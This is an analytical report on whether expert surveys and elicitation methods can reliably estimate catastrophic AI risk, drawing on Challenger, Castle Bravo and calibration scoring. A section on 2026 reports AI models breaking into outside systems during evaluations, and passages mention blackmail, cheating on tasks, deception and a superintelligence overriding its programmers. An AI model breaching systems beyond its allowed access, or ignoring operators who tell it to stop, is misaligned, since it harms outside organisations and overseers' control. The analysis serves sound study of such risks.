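These differences do not measure what would happen if a government slowed AI down. A world with rapid progress probably differs from a slow one in other ways too, such as how much companies invest and how fiercely countries compete. Respondents told to assume rapid progress may have had these conditions in mind as well. A law that slowed progress would change only some of them, so it might reduce the risk by more or less than the table implies.

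The experts' forecasts depend even more on the severity of the harm than on the speed of progress. The median expert thought that the panel's much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, was more likely than not by 2050. Respondents most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Engineers and security specialists have relevant experience with these causes, because software failures and network break-ins have happened many times, but that experience helps much less in judging whether a failure could spread until it killed a tenth of humanity.

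Politics can also change within days. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Forecasters who expected governments to step in were right about their willingness to act, but the suspension does not count because the question covers only first releases and Anthropic had already released both models.

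## What consensus can show about scenarios nobody has tested

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of crashing by counting crashes among similar drivers. Nobody can estimate the risk of the dopamine drip this way, because nobody has ever put a superintelligence in charge of human happiness. For the same reason, there are no safe trials that could set an upper limit on the risk.

### Choosing a comparison

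When experts have no frequencies for an event, they have to reason from other kinds of event. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call a set of comparable past events a reference class. In car insurance, choosing a different class might change the estimate by about 20%. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For human extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these is relevant to the main uncertainties, which are whether people will develop superintelligent AI and whether they will lose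 control of it.

The choice of comparison can change an estimate enormously, even between experts who know the same facts about language models. An expert who thinks of AI as a new technology will notice that no technology has yet wiped out humanity, while one who thinks of it as a new and more capable species will remember that humans drove many other large animals to extinction. Since most respondents to a poll of AI researchers build technology for a living, the median estimate may partly reflect which comparison comes naturally to them.

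Extending a trend doesn't work either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers counting deaths caused by AI and extrapolating to larger disasters, as people do for terrorist attacks. There are too few deaths to establish a good trend. If there were enough, the trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI, not the future systems people worry about.

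A good theory can help predict events that nobody has observed. No recorded asteroid impact has ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. Physicists can also estimate, partly from nuclear test data, how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. No comparable theory connects the size of an AI model, or its score on a test, to the chance that people will lose control of it.

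Experts also get no feedback on their judgments about superintelligence, so a mistaken view can go uncorrected for decades. Without that feedback, they can't develop the trustworthy intuition that Kahneman and Klein found in nurses and fire commanders.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) illustrates the difference between randomness and ignorance with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one of the six faces has a star, but as many as four could, because the three hidden faces might all have one. You might estimate the probability of rolling a star as one in three by assuming that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones.

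Suppose a thousand people look at the same three faces and all answer one in three. Their agreement shows that they read the visible faces correctly and share an assumption about the hidden ones. It doesn't show what is on the hidden faces, and polling another thousand people wouldn't either.

### When the reasoning may be wrong

Scientists sometimes calculate that a disaster nobody has seen is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a figure is not really the probability of the disaster. It is the probability of the disaster if the scientists' argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

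P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that one such report in a thousand contains a serious error, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is 10,000 times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the scientists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. *Probing the Improbable* uses a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if the argument fails, which gives a total of about one in a million.

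The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which is usually a guess. If that chance were only one in a million, the total would be about two in a billion, and the report's figure would be nearly right. Ord and colleagues accept that we can rarely estimate these numbers accurately. They argue only that rough estimates are often enough to show that a tiny probability deserves less trust.

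An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or its calculation contains a mistake. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite hospital studies that imply a dosing error rate of 1–2%, even though patients' lives depend on the arithmetic.

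Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists studied whether it could produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. They put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of failing. It did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out after the collider had been running for five years. The physicists had treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but nobody would be left on a destroyed planet to observe its destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit, so finding a flaw doesn't always mean that the danger is greater.

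Some later figures were even smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a small number on its own.

Independent arguments can reduce the total chance of error. Mangano and a colleague gave three reasons not to fear black holes at the Geneva collider. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, one that didn't evaporate could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which a stable black hole should be unable to do. Third, if both of those arguments were wrong, cosmic rays would long have been making dangerous black holes in dense stars, and the stars would not have lasted as long as astronomers observe.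 If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

A poll usually counts people, not arguments. A thousand physicists who accept the argument about evaporation do not give us the separate argument about stars, though their agreement can make us more confident that somebody would have noticed a simple mistake. The same is true of the dopamine drip scenario. Loosemore calls it incoherent, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero if his reasoning is sound. Suppose we are 90% confident in his reasoning, and would otherwise give a disaster of this kind a 5% chance. The probability of disaster is then 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. A thousand engineers who agreed with him because they found his paper convincing would all be wrong if he was, so their agreement might reasonably raise our 90% only a little.

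Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. Their own argument might also be wrong, but even a 10% chance that they are right to raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to one in a million gives a combined estimate of about one in ten million.

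The formula is harder to apply to poll answers than to calculations. An expert who puts the risk of extinction at 1% may already have allowed for being wrong about AI, so a correction would count the same doubt twice. Another expert might reach 1% by following one argument without questioning it, and a correction would then be appropriate. Most questionnaires don't distinguish between these cases.

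### Confident predictions of disaster

Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument raises an extremely low estimate and lowers an extremely high one. The table applies this to two confident arguments about AI, assuming we would give disaster a 5% chance if we had neither argument.

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Argument implies a one-in-a-billion chance | Argument implies a 99% chance |
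|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 52% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 14.4% |

Both columns move towards 5% as confidence in the argument falls. A long chain of reasoning about how a superintelligence would think can go wrong in at least as many places as a 30-step argument in particle physics, and experimenters have checked fewer of its premises. People who think doom is nearly certain therefore have as much reason to allow for error as people who think it is impossible.

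The two corrections follow the same mathematics but have different practical consequences. Someone who lowers an estimate of doom from 99% to 52% still has good reason to want strong precautions, while someone who raises an estimate from one in a billion to 0.5% may start wanting precautions that previously seemed absurd. Because so much is at stake, doubt usually weakens the case for ignoring a danger more than the case for guarding against it.

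Moderate estimates are also vulnerable to errors in the arguments behind them. If an argument implies a 5% risk and has a 50% chance of being wrong, the total risk could be anywhere from 2.5%, if there is no risk when the argument is wrong, to 52.5%, if disaster is then certain. Ord and colleagues treat moderate figures as fairly safe from this problem, but their examples come mostly from physics, where serious errors are much rarer than we should expect in theories of superintelligence.

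### Challenger

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and managers the very low ones. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

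*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the engineers were right that the chance of loss was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22%. If the managers were right that it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was about 0.025%. The accident was therefore nearly 900 times as probable on the engineers' estimate, and it came close to settling the disagreement on its own.

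Before the accident, a range safety officer had already reviewed nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that these were unmanned rockets, and that manned flight relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman asked why, in that case, their figures differed so much from the engineers' judgment.

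Managers also misread the warning signs. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as the damage that had made a seal fail in an experiment, and officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, there is no safety factor, because something has happened that the builders did not expect or understand.

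This is a good reason to take seriously people who work closely with a system and see its faults, and to doubt that a danger is small because it hasn't yet caused a disaster. It is a weaker reason to trust engineers in general. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the shuttle's main engines, put the engines' chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. A poll of engineers would have combined estimates that differed by a factor of 100 or more, and its median would have depended on how many people the pollsters invited from each organisation.

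The comparison with AI also fails because rocket engineers had more evidence, including records of thousands of flights and damaged seals they could examine. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this difference is one of degree, because the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either and risk managers often have to derive probabilities from experts' qualitative judgments. That is true, but the degree matters because AI engineers have no other superintelligences to study, while the engineers who put the shuttle's risk at 1 in 100 when polled could point to other rockets that had exploded.

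The roles also differ, because the managers at NASA were the optimists, while in AI some of the most alarming estimates, including Dario Amodei's 25%, come from people who run the leading companies. We also remember *Challenger* because the pessimists were right, and presidential reports rarely mention engineers who warned of disasters that never happened.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear device, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Ord and colleagues give it as 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Ord and colleagues attribute the difference to a model that was too narrow. The designers understood the underlying physics but neglected the contribution of lithium-7, an isotope in the fuel that turned out to supply most of the explosion's energy.

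Specialists in a hard science made this error even though they knew the stakes were high. The designers shared the mistaken assumption, so polling more of them would not have exposed it.

But they were not entirely unprepared. The official history, *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), says the yield was "not a total surprise". The scientists running the test had asked the designers for the largest yield they thought possible, and less than two weeks before the explosion the designers gave a figure as high as 15 megatons. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already ordered that the distances for aircraft allow for an even larger yield. Kunkle and Ristvet think his respect for the uncertainties may have prevented immediate deaths. So the same group of experts that estimated the likely yield poorly gave a good answer about the highest yield they should prepare for.

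The yield was also not the main reason radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that it only worsened the contamination. A later 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud of similar size, so the islands would have been contaminated even if Bravo's yield had matched the prediction.

The planners' confidence about fallout came partly from Ivy Mike, the first big thermonuclear test, in 1952. They evacuated the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, before the test, but Mike left puzzlingly little contamination, apparently because most of its debris dispersed into the upper atmosphere. Partly for this reason, the planners decided that they could run the 1954 tests without evacuating nearby atolls. This was too broad a conclusion to draw from Mike, and Bravo exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation.

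Experts at the same tests also judged some unprecedented dangers correctly. Before Mike, some scientists feared that the explosion might cause an underwater landslide and a destructive tsunami. Specialists met in Chicago in September 1952 and agreed that the chance was too small to justify major changes, though they recommended precautions and, if necessary, warnings to populated areas. Others studied whether dust from the explosion could cool the Earth and found no appreciable chance that it would. Neither disaster happened, but this is only modest evidence that their estimates were accurate, because there would probably have been no tsunami even if the chance had been one in five.

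Castle Bravo shows that a group of capable experts can share a mistaken assumption, so a confident consensus about superintelligence could rest on one too. It doesn't show which direction the error would lie in. Later in the same series of tests, scientists cancelled one because new results had convinced them that the device would not work as intended. An assumption shared by AI researchers could likewise make future systems seem safer, more dangerous or more powerful than they are.

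### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that governments should not base policy on any current estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction. They don't object to companies and individuals using these estimates, but they think a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification. If it prevents a company from releasing a model openly, for example, it should be able to explain why the risk is large enough. Saying that the median expert estimate is 5% explains very little, because forecasters have no past cases or reliable theory to point to and can only ask us to trust their judgment.

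Forecasters can normally earn trust through a track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor show why this fails for rare disasters. Suppose two forecasters predict separate sets of events. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so even a one-in-a-million event gets 1%. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, we would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores better. Under the Brier score, another common rule, we would need around a trillion.

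These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, so one can be luckier than the other. If both predicted the same events, much of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Only about a thousand of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. But nobody has a thousand settled questions about disasters that resemble losing control of AI, so the objection still holds.

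Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think that combining many forecasts helps, because the forecasters may share the same biases. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, forecasters who are unsure also have a reason to choose the higher end of their range, because they would receive an infinite penalty if they gave an event no chance and it happened. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' answers.

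Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the numbers communicate much. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that description for people whose estimate is about a thousand times lower. When experts express a vague fear as a precise number, politicians may come away with a different vague feeling from the one the experts had.

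Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack the arguments behind the high estimates. The three work at Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by saying that critics accuse them of endangering the world. They are replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. According to the book, current training methods will produce AI systems with strange preferences, and these systems will kill everyone in pursuit of their goals once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares have not provided a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems. They don't ask to see an actual hostile superintelligence.

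Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations unlike any in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers train these systems to appear friendly, so friendly behaviour is poor evidence of what the systems want. Barnett and colleagues think this reply would justify any suspicion. A coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office could be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but without specific evidence we should assume the coworker is being generous. They also say that the bad behaviour listed in the online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, such as blackmail and cheating on tasks, is recognisably human rather than alien.

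If they are right, a poll in which many researchers accept the book's conclusion would show how persuasive its argument is, but would not test it. But a claim we can't yet test may still be true, and some of the opposing claims are equally hard to test. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe as engineers made cars and aeroplanes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems. They cite the growing obedience of OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this evidence, because they predict failure only after AI becomes too powerful for people to correct. Good behaviour before that point therefore gives us little reason to favour either view, unless we have some other reason to think it will continue afterwards.

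Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but this is also a prediction about an untested situation. As one reader commented on their essay, the uncertainty applies to both sides. If the risk is unknown, policies should work reasonably well whether it is high or negligible.

### Deciding without a reliable number

Governments can't wait for a reliable probability, because continuing as before is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with rough probabilities. Its title refers to the principle that a large enough disaster deserves attention even at a low probability. One objection is that this principle would let anyone block any activity by describing a terrible enough outcome. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. But Narayanan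 and Kapoor dispute the reliability of those probabilities, so this answer will not persuade them.

A policymaker can often do without a precise estimate by working out how high the risk would have to be to justify a given policy. If a precaution costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a disaster that would cost L, it is worth its price when the probability of the disaster is greater than

C / (r × L)

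Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion disaster. The rule is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1%. If we take that chance from the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction from AI, which were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, the two groups would disagree about the rule. If the rule cost $100 million, it would be worthwhile at any chance above 0.01%, and both groups would support it.

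The calculation shows that a poll's unreliability matters a great deal for expensive policies, but matters for cheap ones only if all the estimates are far too high. The policymaker also needs to know how much of the risk the rule would remove (r), which may be as uncertain as the risk itself. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make disaster more likely, then r is negative and no estimate of the risk would justify them.

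Lohn suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. A poll that asks only for a probability could record the same answer, 25%, from two experts who see the evidence very differently. One may have solid evidence, a quarter of it for catastrophe and three-quarters against. The other may think there is almost no evidence, and that the little there is divides in the same proportions. The first expert has grounds for thinking that catastrophe is unlikely, while the second has hardly any grounds for ruling it out.

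A poll can disprove some claims even if the estimates it collects are unreliable. For example, people sometimes say that no serious researcher worries about AI causing human extinction. The ESPAI disproves this, even after a generous allowance for non-response bias, because a fair number of the researchers it polled do worry. It also disproves the claim that researchers agree that doom is near. When a poll shows that many people who know the field regard a scenario as possible, critics who dismiss it should give a reason rather than ridicule it.

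### The break-ins of 2026

Some events test part of a scenario. In 2026 several AI developers, including OpenAI, disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during evaluations. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. These events have quite different implications for different claims about how AI systems behave.

| Behavioural claim | What the break-ins contribute |
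|---|---|
| Models under evaluation never enter outside systems | They disprove it |
| Developers' precautions reliably keep models inside a test | They are strong evidence against it |
| Models frequently break out of tests | They can't settle it without the number of tests in which no model did |
| Models carry on when their operators tell them to stop | They test it only if an operator told a model to stop |
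| A superintelligence would override its programmers' objections | They leave it untested |

If 90% of engineers had said in 2025 that such break-ins would never happen, their agreement would now be irrelevant. Developers could publish how many evaluations they ran, and under what conditions, so that outsiders could calculate a rate and check the claim about frequency.

It is hard to tell from a break-in alone why a model did it. The model might have mistaken a real system for part of the exercise, which would suggest a fault in its understanding or in the design of the test. Or it might have recognised that the system was real and carried on because that was the easiest way to finish the task, which is closer to the dopamine drip scenario. Investigators can look for evidence in the model's recorded actions and reasoning, then repeat the test with clearer information about which systems are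 real.

Both sides of the older dispute can explain the break-ins, so these events, though alarming, may be only weak evidence about which side is right. Yudkowsky's supporters can say that a system pursuing a goal treated a restriction as one more obstacle. Loosemore's supporters can say that his argument concerns a machine intelligent enough to recognise its own mistakes, and that today's models are not. Suppose, using invented figures, that break-ins of this kind had a 90% chance of happening if Yudkowsky was right and a 60% chance if Loosemore was. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, so someone who began by giving Yudkowsky's view a probability of 50% should now raise it to 60%.

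Barnett and colleagues could also claim some support. They argue that AI will pass through intermediate stages, in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that developers will be able to observe and correct problems. Models that can get into outside systems, but that people can still shut down, seem to belong to such a stage. This doesn't show that developers are learning enough from it. If they treat the limited damage as proof of a safety margin, they will repeat the mistake NASA's managers made with the eroded seals. They would do better to establish why the models crossed a boundary and to show, under a wide range of conditions, that later models no longer do so.

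A more informative experiment would compare models of increasing capability. Researchers could give each model a task that is fastest to finish by breaking a restriction, have an operator object partway through, and separately ask the model what its operators would want. Loosemore's argument implies that more capable models should be more willing to stop and check, because they are better at recognising that they may be mistaken. If more capable models were better at describing the operators' wishes but no more likely to respect them, that would favour the view that a system can understand its programmers perfectly well and not care.

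Either result would be more useful than another poll about the dopamine drip, but it would still come from models that researchers could stop. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that behaviour may change once an AI no longer has to accept correction, and no safe experiment can put an AI in that position. Researchers can try to make a weaker model believe it is in that position, but the model might behave differently if it recognised the deception. A poll could record how many experts expect the results to apply to a superintelligence, but the experts would have no examples of such a transition to learn from.

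## Ways to get better evidence from experts

Pollsters can learn more from experts through structured elicitation than through a tick-box form, although neither can give experts experience of a superintelligence. Structured elicitation is a formal procedure for drawing out, testing and combining expert judgments. Governments and engineers have used it for decades where data are scarce, for example to judge how a volcano will behave or how a nuclear plant might fail.

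### Testing the experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed one of the best-known procedures, the classical model, in the late 1980s. Experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions whose answers the pollster knows or will soon learn. In one test question, described in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. Each expert gave a median, a low figure they thought the answer had a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure they thought it had a 5% chance of exceeding.

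These three figures divide the possible answers into four bins. In the long run, a well-calibrated expert should find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in them. If the actual shares over N test questions are s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, the pollster calculates

T = 2N [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

T is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, according to the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

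An expert could do fairly well on a few questions by giving enormous ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the pollster fixes an overall range of possible answers and works out what fraction of it each bin covers (r₁ to r₄). The information score is the average, over all the questions, of

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Suppose two engineers estimate how often models misbehaved in each of ten tests, on a scale from 0 to 100%. To keep the arithmetic simple, each repeats the same three figures for all ten tests.

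| | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Low figure, median, high figure | 20%, 50%, 80% | 45%, 50%, 55% |
| True answers in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Share of the weight | 98% | 2% |

The second engineer is nearly eight times as informative, but six of the ten true answers fell outside that engineer's ranges, and the first engineer's calibration score is more than 400 times as high. The pollster also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, chosen so that the combined group does as well as possible on the test questions. Any cut-off between 0.0018 and 0.83 would remove the second engineer.

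The calibration score can identify bad experts but is too crude to rank good ones. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that the highest possible score on ten questions is 0.83. In their example, an expert whose medians matched four true answers exactly scored only 0.39, because the matches put some answers in a neighbouring bin. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation that a pollster would need 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration, which is more than most engineers would be willing to give. Hanea and Nane recommend asking at least 15 questions.

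Most experts fail even this rough test on questions about their own fields. Of 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later studies were statistically accurate. The experts' ranges were usually too narrow, so a pollster who skips the test should expect engineers' ranges to be too narrow as well.

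### Whether the weights help

Pollsters rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about, so researchers check the weighting method on the test questions, whose answers are known. They set each expert's weight using 80% of these questions, see how well the weighted group does on the rest, and repeat this for every possible split. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that the weighted group beat an equally weighted one in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the weights made no difference. When Cooke and colleagues extended the comparison to 49 studies, the weighted group did better in 42.

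The weighted groups were slightly less well calibrated on the unseen questions, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54, but their narrower ranges more than made up for this. Weighting roughly doubled the combined score when the panel's best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, but raised it by only about a fifth otherwise.

Much of the benefit comes simply from asking for ranges. When researchers averaged the experts' medians, the errors were typically 1.65 times as large as when they combined the experts' full distributions using Cooke's weights, and 1.46 times as large as when they combined the distributions with equal weights. For the ground beef question, the average of the medians was 533, while both combined distributions had medians close to 200. Pollsters should therefore ask for ranges instead of single best guesses, even if they have no suitable test questions.

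Cooke and his collaborators produced much of this evidence, and other researchers have had mixed results. In an early check, Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and tested the group on it. Weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Colson and Cooke object that this method is biased against weighting, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight when the group is tested on it.

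### Test questions about AI behaviour

Hanea and Nane rank test questions by how closely they resemble the questions of interest. In the best test questions, experts predict results that are in the same subject and will be known shortly after the poll. Existing results in the same subject are acceptable if the experts haven't seen them, and so are predictions in a neighbouring subject. Existing results from a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

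A poll about how often next year's models will attempt blackmail in a simulation can ask the best kind of question, one whose answers can be checked against an experiment. Laboratories run such experiments all the time, and a pollster could collect forecasts a few weeks before a laboratory publishes its results. Anyone who had already seen a result would have to skip that question.

For the dopamine drip, the nearest available questions are about models that people can still shut down. Biologists faced a milder version of this problem when a parasite appeared in a new species of oyster, so they tested experts on the same parasite in another oyster and on a related parasite in the same oyster. But oysters have far more in common with one another than a superintelligence may have with today's models, and Hanea and Nane say that researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate even between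 closely related subjects. An engineer's high score is a good reason to trust their forecasts about next year's models, but a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts about a superintelligence.

The answers to test questions about AI also tend to be correlated, since unexpectedly fast progress raises AI scores in many subjects at once. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that this makes well-calibrated experts look poorly calibrated, because Cooke's formula counts one surprise many times. In simulations, a test that should have failed 5% of perfectly calibrated experts failed up to 68% of them. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

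Adding more questions of the same kind provides limited evidence when their answers are correlated. If the underlying correlation between every pair is at least 0.25, no number of questions can provide more evidence than about 15 independent ones. A pollster should therefore choose questions about different behaviours, from different laboratories, including some whose answers don't depend much on how capable the models are.

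Experts also often make the same mistakes. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined a study of ice sheets in which 20 experts answered 16 test questions. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true answers fell within the experts' ranges. Differences between the experts' averages explained less than 2%, so no expert was consistently much higher or lower than the others. The experts could still have differed in skill, because someone who is far too high half the time and far too low the other half has the same average as a well-calibrated expert. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of 49 panels, the shuffled panels could not reproduce the differences in performance seen in the real ones.

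### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Testing can show which experts to trust, while a Delphi study lets experts learn from one another by showing them each other's answers and reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the MIT study of 24 AI risks, used this method.

To qualify for Saeri and colleagues' survey, people needed two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited 826 people from a list they had compiled and from participants' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Up to 40% of the 272 participants may therefore have come through the researchers' professional networks or a public form that let anyone apply. Nearly all participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine worked for frontier AI companies.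 The researchers acknowledge that experts who put themselves forward may be unusually worried.

Participants rated only the risks on which they considered themselves expert. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and then assuming that they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. The researchers deliberately kept the second description brief, so participants may have imagined quite different policies.

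The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, participants saw anonymous comments and charts of the group's answers, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 with no new safeguards | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
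| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

With pragmatic measures, the number of risks for which participants gave the catastrophic level an average above 10% fell from 18 to five, but all 24 stayed above 5%. Participants differed sharply over how many points to give that level, so these averages don't show that most of them put each of the 18 risks above 10%.

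The fourth risk in the table is the closest to a claim about how AI systems behave. In their comments, some participants noted that models had already shown they could deceive people. Others thought that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm would come from values people had put into it. These comments give more information about the disagreement than the 17% figure does.

### What the study counted as a catastrophe

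The study's thresholds of a million deaths and $100 billion in losses are hard to treat as equivalent. A loss of $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output. If the two thresholds were equally bad, each life would be valued at $100,000, far less than regulators in rich countries assume when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

The researchers first set the financial threshold for catastrophic harm at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some harms already cost more than that each year. The level below catastrophic still ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls into neither level.

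Other definitions differ. LEAP's requires more than 800 million deaths. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that California's law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Readers can't work out the chance of mass deaths from the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The researchers could have made this possible by asking participants to divide their catastrophic points among deaths, financial losses and other harms.

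### Learning or conformity

If participants' answers move closer together between rounds, they may have learned from each other's comments, or they may dislike being outliers. Conformity can narrow the range of answers without adding any information about AI. Suppose three experts put a risk at 2%, 10% and 30%, and each moves halfway towards their average of 14% just to conform. Their new answers are 8%, 12% and 22%. The range has halved, but the average is still 14%.

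Saeri and colleagues report only the final ratings, not how they changed from round to round, so readers can't tell which of these happened. To save time, the researchers pre-filled each person's earlier ratings, which may have discouraged changes of either kind. Participants also read AI-written summaries of the comments, which may have influenced them.

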